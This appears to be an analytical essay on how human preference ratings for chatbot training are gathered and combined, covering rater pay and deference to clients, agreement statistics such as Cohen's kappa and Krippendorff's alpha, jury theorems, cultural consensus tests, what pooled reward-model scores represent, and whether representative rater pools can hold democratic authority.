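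A developer could measure how much its guidelines change raters' judgements by showing some of the same pairs to a separate group and asking for their personal preferences. This takes many raters per pair. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion needs dozens or even hundreds of people for each item, and they cite a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people but covered only 15 texts. With 100 raters per pair, an estimate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Checking 300 contested pairs this way would take 30,000 judgements, which is feasible for a large developer, but checking a million comparisons would not be.

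## How pay and dependence bear on the judgements

A developer usually pays its raters and can stop giving them work, whether it asks them to apply its guidelines or to give their own opinions. Critics claim that this arrangement wrongs raters, for example through low pay or refused wages, and that raters' dependence on the developer distorts the data.

An annotator's pay doesn't by itself show whether their labels are accurate. A worker earning $2 an hour may still identify every insult in a batch of posts correctly. A lawyer earning $90 an hour may choose the answers she thinks the client prefers because she wants her contract renewed. Higher pay would help the first worker but might not change the lawyer's labels.

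The main fieldwork covers data annotation in general, which means labelling images, video and text for machine learning. Raters who compare chatbot answers often find work through the same kinds of platforms and vendors, but their tasks and pay can be very different, so findings about image labelling apply only partly to them.

### Low pay and rejected work

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) proposes questions for documenting how people labelled a dataset, and reviews research on crowdworkers, who take small tasks through online platforms. Surveys on two platforms found average pay between $1 and $5.50 an hour. Another study found that median pay on Mechanical Turk was $3.76 an hour, or $2.83 when unpaid work was counted. These figures are several years old and don't describe all rating work. Meta, for instance, paid at least $28 an hour for Community Alignment.

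On many platforms, the client decides whether work is good enough before paying for it. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. The figure could be that high even if clients rejected only a small share of work, because someone who completes 1,000 tasks, each with a 0.3% chance of rejection, has a 95% chance of at least one. But even a few rejections can keep a worker from getting later tasks, because clients often select workers by their record. Ali and colleagues admitted only people with approval ratings above 95%, so a newcomer with six rejections in her first 100 tasks wouldn't have qualified.

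Workers have little chance to contest a rejection. According to Díaz and colleagues, unclear instructions often cause rejections, yet clients can block workers who send them feedback. Some platforms also let clients keep work they have refused to pay for. Díaz and colleagues quote a researcher, Roberts, who says this "enables wage theft". Using a worker's labels without paying for them wrongs her even if they are all accurate.

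Pay can also change a dataset without anyone misreporting a view. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) points out that wages affect who is willing to do the work. A client that doubled its rates might get different labels simply because different people applied. A developer can look for this change in the pool by recording who its raters are, but deference to the client is harder to see.

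### How a rater's income could influence a label

In the proposed mechanism, the client decides which answers are correct. A rater who disagrees risks rejection or removal, so she learns to predict the expected answer and gives that instead of her own. Gold items are one way for a client to enforce its answers.

Suppose a rater finds a joke offensive but thinks there is a 70% chance that the client doesn't. She earns 10 cents per item, and the client checks one item in ten against its own answers. She has a 7% chance of failing a check if she reports her own view, and a 3% chance if she reports the view she expects the client to hold. Reporting her own view therefore costs her an average of 0.4 cents if a failed check loses her only the fee for that item, and $8 if it ends a job that would have paid her another $200.

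In this example, most of the pressure comes from the income she could lose later, so a rater with other good work is freer to disagree. Better pay could even increase the pressure if she can't find similar pay elsewhere. With $400 of future income at stake, honesty would cost her $16.

Raters who predict the client's opinion give the client what it needs if their job is to apply its judgement on its behalf. But if the client is consulting them for evidence or as an authority, it gets their guess at its own opinion and may mistake that for what they think.

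The mechanism also requires raters to have some idea of what the client expects. That may be hard to guess when they are comparing two long answers about gardening. On a sensitive subject, though, a rater might guess that an AI company prefers the more cautious answer. If many raters made that guess and acted on it, a reward model would learn to score cautious answers higher, even though the raters themselves didn't prefer them.

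### What annotation workers say and do

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied how workers decide what an image shows. They spent several weeks at two annotation companies and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers and engineers elsewhere. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people from poor neighbourhoods and paid them salaries equivalent to $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum. The one in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid most of them by the picture.

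In one project, a potential client asked the Buenos Aires company to count and classify vehicles in video from a petrol station, without saying which categories to use. The team could have used its own judgement, but the worker in charge of quality said they tried "to guess what the client would value the most". The client was testing several companies before awarding a contract, so the workers' employer had a strong reason to please it. Fear of losing a fee for each wrong label can't explain the guessing, because the workers were on salaries.

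A reviewer at the same company described an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she "had been wrong all along". If she meant this, the correction had changed her mind, and she wouldn't have given her original view even in an anonymous questionnaire.

In a project on faces at the Sofia company, workers had to assign each person a sex, an age group and one of seven ethnic labels, including "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino". The researchers expected them to find this difficult, but the worker who managed the project said, "Everything is clear!" Most workers at both companies described the labels as self-evident, and when they were unsure they asked their superiors.

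Miceli and colleagues interpret this through the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the power to impose meanings that people come to accept as natural. That is plausible for the ethnic labels, which another client could easily have drawn up differently. It is hard to test as a general explanation, because workers' objections and their agreement would both count as evidence that the client had imposed its categories. Workers may also accept some labels because they are obvious, such as "door" for a damaged car door. They also had a good reason to defer that was unrelated to fear, since the client knew what the product was for and they often didn't.

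Another limitation of the Sofia interviews is that the company's founder proposed the interviewees. Most of them spoke limited English, and a colleague sometimes translated for them. People who depend on a company may be careful about what they tell visitors its founder has invited.

For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, three researchers at Google, interviewed 25 annotation workers in India, 10 people from the industry and 12 who use annotated data. The workers mostly labelled images and video for the car industry, and many had full-time jobs. They still described intense pressure. One worker's daily target rose from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65, and work sent back for correction didn't count towards it.

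Another worker labelled grass beside a road, and the client rejected the result because it didn't separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the guidelines. He replied that the two could be impossible to tell apart in some images, and that the difference didn't matter where a fence would keep the car away. His superiors dismissed this as laziness. Only one of the 25 described a client adopting a suggestion, and it concerned a magnifying-glass icon in the software.

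The pressure that Wang and colleagues describe could damage data by making raters hurry. A hurried rater might miss a false claim or choose the answer that looks better organised. More time would help with that, but it wouldn't make a rater who is worried about her job more willing to contradict the client.

### Threats in written instructions

The clearest evidence that clients threaten workers with loss of work or pay comes from Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022). They collected 210 instruction documents from a company in Buenos Aires and three platforms operating in Venezuela, and conducted 55 interviews. One client described its task as a "high paying job" and warned that workers who weren't accurate would lose access to it. Another began, "We value your individual opinion", and ended, "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid."

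That second client appears to have asked people to score search features, which is closer to rating chatbot answers than drawing boxes around cars is. Its warning about "low quality" was reasonable if it meant random clicking, but if it meant disagreement with the client, the instructions gave workers incompatible signals. A rater who can't tell which the client means has a reason to avoid answers the client might disagree with.

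Gonzalo, a worker on one of the platforms, said that the guidelines on hate speech gave simple examples, but real posts were harder and workers had to interpret them. As a Latino, he would read "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but he believed that the client wouldn't and would mark his answer wrong. This is almost exactly the compliance mechanism that critics describe, though it is one worker's account and there is no record of how he labelled such posts. Miceli and Posada add that platform workers couldn't send feedback to clients, so he had no way to question the standard.

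OpenAI and Anthropic were easier for raters to reach in their 2022 projects. Such contact lets raters point out a bad rule, but a developer that wants independent opinions may have to answer questions about how the task works while refusing to discuss particular answers.

### How much a large review adds

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) makes the most general version of the compliance claim. It says that data workers in insecure jobs put compliance with the client ahead of honest judgement to avoid economic penalties, and calls this "performative alignment".

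Their review covers papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences on computing and its social effects. They began with 30,897 records, reduced them to 3,043 with a keyword search, and kept 489 after reading titles and abstracts and 346 after reading the full papers. Three researchers then sorted the 346 into themes. This method shows systematically what a field discusses, but it doesn't test whether each claim is true, and 346 isn't the number of papers that support the claim about compliance.

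Munir and colleagues cite three studies for their statement that the threat of non-payment makes workers suppress their own views. Miceli and Posada's study is good evidence of written threats, but weaker evidence of what workers then do. *Whose AI Dream?* covers salaried workers who mostly labelled roads and vehicles. It supports a claim about pressure and ignored feedback, but provides little evidence about hidden cultural views. The third study, by Varanasi and colleagues (2022), is about low-income women's experiences of crowd work.

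These sources are also less independent than they look. Posada and Wang co-wrote both the review and the studies it cites. The Argentine company in Miceli's 2022 study appears to be the same one as in her 2020 study. Researchers often have good reasons to cite their own work, but several citations here draw on a small group of people and workplaces.

The review also says that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised data because they don't work under the threat of non-payment. Judging by their titles, the three papers it cites for this are about paid and unpaid contributors, conversations on images, and algorithmic discrimination, so at most the first seems likely to be relevant. Even if volunteers are more accurate, the reason could be that they know more about the subject rather than that they are free from that threat.

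### An experiment that could settle it

Interviews can establish that workers feel pressure and try to anticipate what clients want, and they can uncover causes that nobody thought to measure. But none of the fieldwork described here compares the labels people give when their income is at risk with those they give when it isn't. The fieldwork therefore makes it credible that this pressure affects labels, but doesn't show how many labels change as a result.

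Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments showing that people can change their answers to please an employer when psychologists tell them to. A rater might not do so unprompted.

A more direct experiment would recruit all the raters on the same terms, since different advertised wages could attract different people. It would then randomly assign them either guaranteed payment or payment only if the client accepted their work. Everyone would see the same pairs and the same hint about what the client preferred. If the threat of rejection makes raters defer to the client, their labels on contested pairs should move towards the hint. If it mainly makes them more careful, their labels should be more accurate on pairs with a clear right answer. The experimenters could vary pay or anonymity in the same way.

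The experiment wouldn't have to be large. Suppose 50% of raters with guaranteed payment choose the client's preferred answer, compared with 60% of those who risk rejection. If each person made one judgement, about 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers could run this on their own platforms for far less than they spend on an ordinary batch of preference data.

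A promise of fair pay, like the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, addresses part of the complaint about how companies treat raters, but it doesn't show that those raters feel free to disagree.

### Whether overruling a rater is an epistemic injustice

Munir and colleagues describe the treatment of data workers as a matter of epistemic justice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker popularized the idea in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, where she argues that a person can be wronged specifically as someone who knows things. In what she calls testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Her best-known example is a jury that disbelieves a truthful witness because he is Black.

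A rater hired to apply someone else's standard isn't obviously wronged as a knower when a developer corrects her. If the developer asks whether a joke complies with company policy and then changes her answer, it hasn't disbelieved anything she said about her own experience. Similarly, a newspaper editor doesn't wrong a proofreader as a knower by changing her spelling to match the house style. The policy may be bad and the rater's wages may be unfair, but those are separate complaints.

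She can still be wronged in this way when she reports something she is in a position to know. The worker who explained that dry grass and gravel looked alike was giving evidence about the images. If a stereotype about annotation workers led his superiors to assume he was lazy, that comes close to Fricker's idea. If they understood his point but the client refused to pay for a change, they treated him badly without doubting his word. Wang and colleagues report the incident from his side, so it isn't clear which happened.

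What Gonzalo's example shows depends on how the client describes the labels. A client enforcing a narrow policy can say that the post doesn't break the policy and still accept that many Latinos find the post hateful. If the client presents the same labels as evidence of what people find hateful, marking Gonzalo wrong treats him as unreliable on a subject he probably knows better than the client does.

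Munir and colleagues go further and call the silencing of minority views through aggregation "epistemic violence". That term is too strong if it covers every outvoted rater, because people can take a rater's view seriously and still outvote her. Some of their practical proposals don't depend on the term, including their recommendations that workers help write guidelines and record the decisions they make in cases the guidelines don't cover. A developer who kept such a record could overrule a rater's label and still use the information she recorded.

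## What agreement among raters shows

The last of the five premises behind treating preference labels as human values is that combining the labels recovers what raters share. If it does, outvoting a rater makes sense. Developers often cite inter-rater agreement as evidence for this premise, but raters can give the same label for several reasons, and only some of those reasons support the premise.

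### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each judge 100 jokes, and each marks 90 as acceptable and 10 as offensive. Both mark 82 of the jokes as acceptable and 2 as offensive, so they agree on 84. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

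Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the jokes, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The low figure makes sense because the raters agreed on only 2 of the 18 jokes that at least one of them found offensive. If each rater had marked half the jokes as offensive, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

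Krippendorff's alpha is similar: it is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the jokes, it is about 0.12. Researchers often prefer it because it allows any number of raters, handles missing labels, and can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, a paper on image labelling, give the usual interpretation, in which 0.4 or more is moderate agreement, 0.6 substantial and 0.8 near-perfect. The toxicity ratings that Ali and colleagues collected had an alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group, which is weak to barely moderate agreement by that convention.

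When raters have to choose between two outputs in random order, chance agreement is 50%. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.45.

All of these statistics measure reliability, not accuracy.

### Where agreement comes from

Suppose 95 of 100 raters prefer a polite refusal to a mildly offensive joke. They may all have noticed that the refusal is the better answer, or they may have similar backgrounds and share a taste that other people don't. The guidelines may have told them to prefer refusals, or the developer may have removed raters who would have chosen the joke. Munir and colleagues would add that some may be complying with what they think the client wants.

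A developer can't tell from these labels alone why the raters agree, but can test each explanation by collecting more labels. If shared background explains the agreement, raters recruited from another population should choose differently. If the guidelines explain it, agreement should fall when similar raters judge the same outputs without the guidelines. If screening out applicants explains it, the rejected applicants should disagree with the raters who stayed.

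Removing raters can greatly increase agreement even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 people apply for rating work. On any item, 600 of them choose the developer's answer 90% of the time, and the other 400 choose it 50% of the time. Two applicants picked at random will agree on about 62% of items. The developer then gives everyone a 20-item test and keeps those who match its answers on at least 15. About 593 of the 600 will pass, but only about 8 of the 400. People who usually choose the developer's answer now make up about 99% of the pool, and agreement between two random raters has risen to 81%.

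OpenAI used a similar cut-off to screen raters for InstructGPT, but the screened raters agreed with one another slightly less often than the unscreened evaluators did. Screening in practice therefore doesn't always raise agreement this much.

The test result doesn't show why the 400 failed. They may have been clicking at random, in which case removing them improves the data. But they could have been applying a different standard that matches the developer's on half the items. If each followed that standard 90% of the time, they would choose the developer's answer 50% of the time overall. Probably none of them would pass a test with ten items where the standards match and ten where they conflict.

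The developer could distinguish these cases by measuring how often the rejected applicants agree with one another. Random clickers would agree on 50% of items, and people with a shared standard would agree on 82%. The developer already has the test answers needed for this check.

### Errors that raters share

The best argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If voters all have the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and they are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of 3, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

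The weakest assumption is that raters err independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* that anything that influences several voters at once can make their errors coincide, even if they never talk to each other. Jurors may all see the same misleading evidence or sit in the same overheated room. Raters see the same outputs, so a false but confident answer can mislead many of them. They may also have read the same guidelines and relied on the same half-remembered facts.

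A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n ratings is about as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters count as about 9 independent raters, and adding more can never raise that number above 10. At a correlation of 0.01, 100 raters count as about 50. The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to majority votes, but it shows why a developer may gain more from making raters less alike than from hiring more of them.

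The theorem does not apply to a misleading item, even when that item is considered separately. Raters' remaining errors may well be independent once the misleading answer is held fixed, but Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the other assumption then fails, because the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right on such an item. In their example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. Adding jurors to that trial makes a wrong verdict more likely.

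They therefore defend a weaker theorem, in which larger groups are more accurate overall but never become infallible. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time on nine items out of ten, and 20% of the time on the tenth. One rater will be right on 74% of items, a majority of three on about 82%, and a majority of a very large pool on about 90%. On the remaining 10% of items, about 80% of the large pool will choose the wrong answer, so the majority will almost certainly be wrong.

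Influence from one person can do similar damage. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model by Boland and colleagues in which each voter copies an opinion leader with a certain probability and otherwise judges alone. If p is each voter's chance of being right when judging alone, a very large group stays reliable only if the chance of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p). For voters who are right 60% of the time, the chance of copying must be below one in six. A researcher who answers raters' questions in a shared chat room could easily have that much influence.

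Raters sometimes still have good reason to talk to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion can make a group more reliable by spreading good evidence. For example, a rater who knows that antibiotics don't work on viruses should tell the others.

Condorcet's theorem also doesn't apply to questions with no correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the wording of a question can determine whether it has one. Asking British voters whether they *prefer* to stay in the European Union is a question about their preferences, while asking whether membership is *better for the UK* seems to be a question of fact. Similarly, a majority of raters may be more reliable than one rater about which answer contains a mistake. But if raters are asked which poem they like better, none of them is wrong, and the majority vote shows only which poem is more popular.

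### A test for one shared answer key

Anthropologists use a method called cultural consensus theory to check whether people share a set of answers. When they ask members of a community about plants or diseases, they often don't know which answers are correct by local standards, or who knows the subject well. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed in *Culture as Consensus* how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement.

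Cultural consensus theory assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently given that key, and that each person is as likely to know the answer to one question as to another. It also assumes that people guess when they don't know an answer. With two options per question, two people who know 80% and 50% of the answers should both know 40% of them (0.8 × 0.5). They should give the same answer 70% of the time, because they will also match by chance on half of the remaining 60%. With three or more people, there are enough pairs to estimate how much each person knows from how often they agree. The method then gives more weight to knowledgeable people when estimating the answer key.

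Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The estimates of how much each student knew, calculated without the correct answers, correlated at 0.93 with actual scores. The method also recovered the right answer to 39 of the questions. With only four of the students, two of them poor performers, it recovered 37. So agreement can be good evidence of knowledge when the assumptions hold.

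The exception was the statement that an actor called Burton starred in *Spartacus*. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most students marked the statement as true. The calculation assigned near-certainty to almost every answer, so its confidence levels did little to flag this mistake.

Romney and colleagues use factor analysis to test whether people share one answer key. The method looks for a few underlying patterns, called factors, that could explain who agrees with whom. If there is only one key, one factor should be several times larger than any other, and everyone should be positively related to it. They applied the test to answers about 27 diseases from people in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people judged whether each disease is contagious, the largest factor explained 69% of the variation and the next 8%, so they clearly shared a set of beliefs. When 23 people judged whether each disease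 needs "hot" or "cold" medicine, the two largest factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people were negatively related to the larger one. Analyzing only the other 12 didn't produce one dominant factor either.

A majority vote would still have labeled every disease "hot" or "cold," and those labels would have looked like a shared local belief when none existed.

A developer could run this test on rater data before combining it, but only if many raters had judged the same outputs, and developers usually pay for one rater per comparison. *Cultural consensus theory*, a later guide to the method, says the formal model is limited to categorical answers, which would include a choice between two outputs. But Romney and colleagues designed the model for shared knowledge and say that "preference" data need other models. A failed test would be a reason not to treat preference labels as noisy reports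 of a single answer.

Passing the test is less informative than failing it. Raters who had all learned the developer's guidelines would pass, as would a pool from which the developer had removed everyone who used a different standard. The test can also miss a minority if the developer looks only at the size of the factors. Suppose 80 raters share one answer key, 20 share another, and the two keys match on half the items. The largest factor would be about four times the size of the next, which would suggest that all the raters share one key. The 20 would appear to know almost nothing, and the method would give them almost no weight.

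### What a pooled score represents

A reward model produces a single ranking even when raters don't share one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which ranking it produces. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the data given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which criterion they applied.

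Under idealized conditions, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons provably ranks outputs by their Borda count, which here is the share of raters who prefer an output to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any output any score. Real datasets don't provide such comparisons, and many prompts have only two outputs, for which the Borda count and a majority vote pick the same winner.

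With three outputs, the one a majority prefers to each of the others can differ from the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But A wins 55% of its comparisons, while B wins 72.5% on average because all 100 raters prefer it to C. The reward model will therefore score B highest.

B may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the developer had never generated C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won instead, with the same raters and the same preferences. The raters' apparent agreement therefore depends partly on which outputs the developer shows them.

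Raters can also exploit the rule. If A's 55 supporters pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a Borda count can give raters this incentive to misreport. Misreporting effectively takes some knowledge of how others will vote, so it is a bigger concern for organised groups than for isolated workers.

Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to US colleges. Most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families pay for college. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants and the other 20% gain 10, the average user gains 1.2 points. But 80% of raters will choose the response that leaves the grants out, so the reward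 model will score the response that mentions them lower.

If the poorer students gained only 1 point, the average user would lose 0.6, but the labels would be the same. This is why no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. The rankings do match if hidden context affects every output in the same random way, which is plausible for ordinary inattention but not for a subject that matters far more to one group. Giving strong feelings more weight isn't always an improvement, though, and the researchers caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

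They also propose a way to detect such problems. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single score, and the range should be wider where hidden context makes raters disagree. They tested it on Anthropic's data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, the outputs explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two without telling the model which was which. The method therefore detected that raters were answering different questions. It has not been shown to detect raters who answer the same question with different values, which is the harder case for a developer.

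### Several acceptable answers

Forced comparisons also don't show whether raters find more than one answer acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in Malaysia, where people can reasonably disagree even about the date of independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined.

Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three models each answered every prompt, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept as many answers as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two participants accepted more than one answer. Chua and colleagues call the extra answers hidden consensus, because a system that kept only the most accepted answer would discard them.

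That percentage is close to what would be expected if participants had no tendency to agree on which answers were acceptable. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each had accepted answers independently at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one answer with majority support. The paper's other figures are also close to what independent acceptance would produce.

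| Result | Reported | Expected from independent acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more answers that a majority accepted | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Prompts with two or more answers that all three participants accepted | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| Judgements of a prompt in which one participant accepted two or more answers | 70.1% | 71.7% |
| Share of a participant's acceptances that went to answers with majority support | 71% to 100% | 88% on average |

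Chua and colleagues found no sign that people who accepted many answers chose ones with less support from others (r = −0.09, p = 0.71), and they argue from this that these participants weren't accepting answers indiscriminately. But we would also expect no relationship if people accepted answers independently, because the number of answers one person accepts doesn't affect what the other two accept. The pattern also appears in both languages and across many topics, but a high acceptance rate would produce it everywhere.

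The paper also reports that keeping a single winner changes which answers seem most popular. Answers labelled A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although participants accepted B answers most often overall. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, and Chua and colleagues don't say how they broke the ties. If participants had accepted each kind of answer independently at its actual rate, and every tie had gone to the earlier letter, A, B and C would have won about 58, 35 and 14 prompts. A's lead may therefore come from breaking ties in alphabetical order.

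The written reasons are better evidence that some of the discarded answers had merit. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. These participants evidently thought about what they were accepting. But the researchers chose four examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common this was, and accepting two sensible answers doesn't require two cultural perspectives. The models' answers also sometimes took the same cautious position, which would make it easy to accept several.

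The study shows that these participants often found more than one answer acceptable, which a forced choice would have hidden, but not that they agreed on which ones. To show agreement, a researcher would need more than three people per prompt and would have to check whether some answers got more support than expected by chance.

### Disagreement over where hate begins

When raters disagree, a developer needs to know whether they interpreted the item differently or set different thresholds for a label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines this in HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, each labelled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on 950 of the test posts. On 405 of these (42.6%), they were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

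Muhumuza and colleagues interpret this as a sign that raters have different thresholds for hate. That is plausible, but "offensive" is also the middle label on a rough scale of severity. Careless raters can err in either direction from it, so we would expect more disagreement there even if raters' values didn't conflict.

Their stronger evidence comes from the words that raters highlighted to justify their labels. If disagreement came from misreading, raters who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. On the posts divided between hate and offence, the average overlap (where 1 means identical highlights) was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

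The researchers also trained three classifiers, one on majority labels, one on the proportions of raters who chose each label, and one that predicted each rater's label separately. All three matched the majority label on about 80% of the posts where raters agreed, but on only 55% to 58% of the rest. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because when two raters outvote a third, the raters themselves match the majority only 67% of the time on average.

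Training on majority labels also made the classifier more confident in its mistakes. On the posts that raters split between hate and offence, its average confidence when wrong was 71%, compared with 50% for the model that predicted individual raters' labels. Averaging many predictions tends to lower confidence, but the model trained on proportions did no such averaging and its confidence was also lower, at 65%. This is consistent with the concern that majority labels train a model to treat a 2 to 1 vote as a settled answer.

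Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post, with no information about their backgrounds, aren't enough to distinguish differences in raters' thresholds from noise, because a dissenting rater may have misread the post. They used one dataset and one type of language model, and they didn't test RLHF. They present the extension to reward models as a hypothesis.

### When agreement is good evidence

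Despite these problems, agreement can be strong evidence when it holds across different raters and instructions. A developer could recruit two pools of raters through different vendors in different places, without screening either pool for agreement with the developer. Different teams could write each pool's guidelines without sharing worked examples. If both pools still preferred the same outputs, one pool's screening rules, local tastes or guidelines would be a much weaker explanation for the agreement.

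Suppose the majority in each of two pools of raters is right on 80% of questions with a correct answer. If the pools' mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. Now suppose that half of each pool's mistakes come from something that misleads everyone, such as a convincing falsehood. When the pools agree, they are then right only about 86% of the time. That is still better than either pool alone, but adding more pools of the same kind could never raise it above 90%.

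Anthropic's paid raters and Chatbot Arena's unpaid voters worked under different conditions, yet both tended to favour the more agreeable answer. This rough comparison makes it unlikely that pay or one company's guidelines created the preference. People in both groups may simply like being agreed with, or seeing others agreed with, so the shared preference doesn't show that agreeable answers are better.

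## Whether a representative pool can give ratings authority

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a one-sided letter urging neighbours to vote against the mayor. One output is the letter, and the other is a summary of the case for and against her. A developer shows the pair to 1,000 people who represent the public, and 600 prefer the letter. The developer's staff think a chatbot shouldn't write partisan persuasion. If there is no correct answer, Condorcet's theorem gives the staff no reason to defer to the 600, and they would need a reason that doesn't depend on the 600 being right.

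In Coyne's terms that reason would be authority, which raters have because of whom they represent. The argument for it needs three premises:

1. People affected by a model's behaviour have a claim to a say in it.
2. A randomly chosen, representative group can exercise that claim for them.
3. The developer has bound itself to follow the group's decision.

If all three are true, the developer should let the model write the letter even though it still thinks this is a mistake.

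### Who has a claim to a say

*Democratising AI* (2023), which distinguishes the different meanings of that phrase, gives a broad version of the first premise. It describes the goal as making decisions about AI reflect the will and preferences of the people they affect. But being affected by a decision can't be enough by itself to give someone a say in it. A bakery that stops selling rye bread affects its customers, but that doesn't give them a vote on what it bakes.

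Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine a narrower argument, that people need a say because the developer's choices may coerce them. A model that refuses to write the letter limits what the user can do with it, though it doesn't order her to do anything. Whether this is coercion depends on her alternatives. If an assistant won't buy meat for her but she can easily use another one or go to a shop, she is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan supermarket. She may be coerced, though, if that assistant has become the standard way to shop.

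Steingrüber and Baum therefore suggest keeping several differently aligned systems available. Having several companies offer models may not achieve this. When Zhang and colleagues compared 21 models, nearly all leaned towards the same values in English, so a user who switched models would often have received much the same answer.

Switching also doesn't help people who aren't users, such as the mayor and the neighbours who receive the letter. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, think the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision affects third parties, when people can't easily avoid its effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of consulting the people affected. A rule about political persuasion plausibly meets these conditions, but a choice between a cheerful and a neutral tone doesn't. The first premise is defensible for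 decisions like the rule about persuasion.

A developer might try to respect moral disagreement without asking anyone. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weighs each moral view by how likely it is to be right. Suppose the developer gives 60% to the view that writing the letter is good, worth 2 points, and 40% to the view that it is harmful, worth −5. The expected value is −0.8, so under this rule the model should refuse. But the developer chose the percentages and put rival moral views on one scale, so anyone who objected to the developer deciding alone would object to those numbers for the same reason.

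### Choosing representatives by lot

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero defends choosing legislators by lot in his 2014 article "Against Elections". He argues that powerful interests can capture politicians because voters know too little about what politicians do to hold them accountable. He would replace the general legislature with many single-issue ones, whose members are drawn by lot and hear from experts before they decide. Coyne cites this article to support his claim that a random group can have some authority over everyone else.

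A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of being chosen, and the people it selects don't owe their seats to a sponsor. Rater pools are rarely chosen this way. A pool that matches the census on age and gender may still come entirely from people who have signed up for online studies, so that everyone else had no chance of selection.

Even a real lottery can produce an unrepresentative group, because some people refuse to take part. Suppose organisers invite 20,000 people at random, a quarter of whom follow politics closely. If 10% of that quarter accept and 2% of the others do, the group will have 500 people who follow politics closely and 300 who don't. To correct this, the organisers would have to ask those who accept about their political interest, then draw the final members so that a quarter follow politics closely. Balancing the group by age and gender wouldn't correct it.

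A bigger difference is that Guerrero's legislators would deliberate, whereas a rater normally works alone, choosing between two outputs. She may like the letter without considering what would happen if the model wrote a million of them, each tailored to its reader. She might decide differently after hearing from election officials and people who disagree with her.

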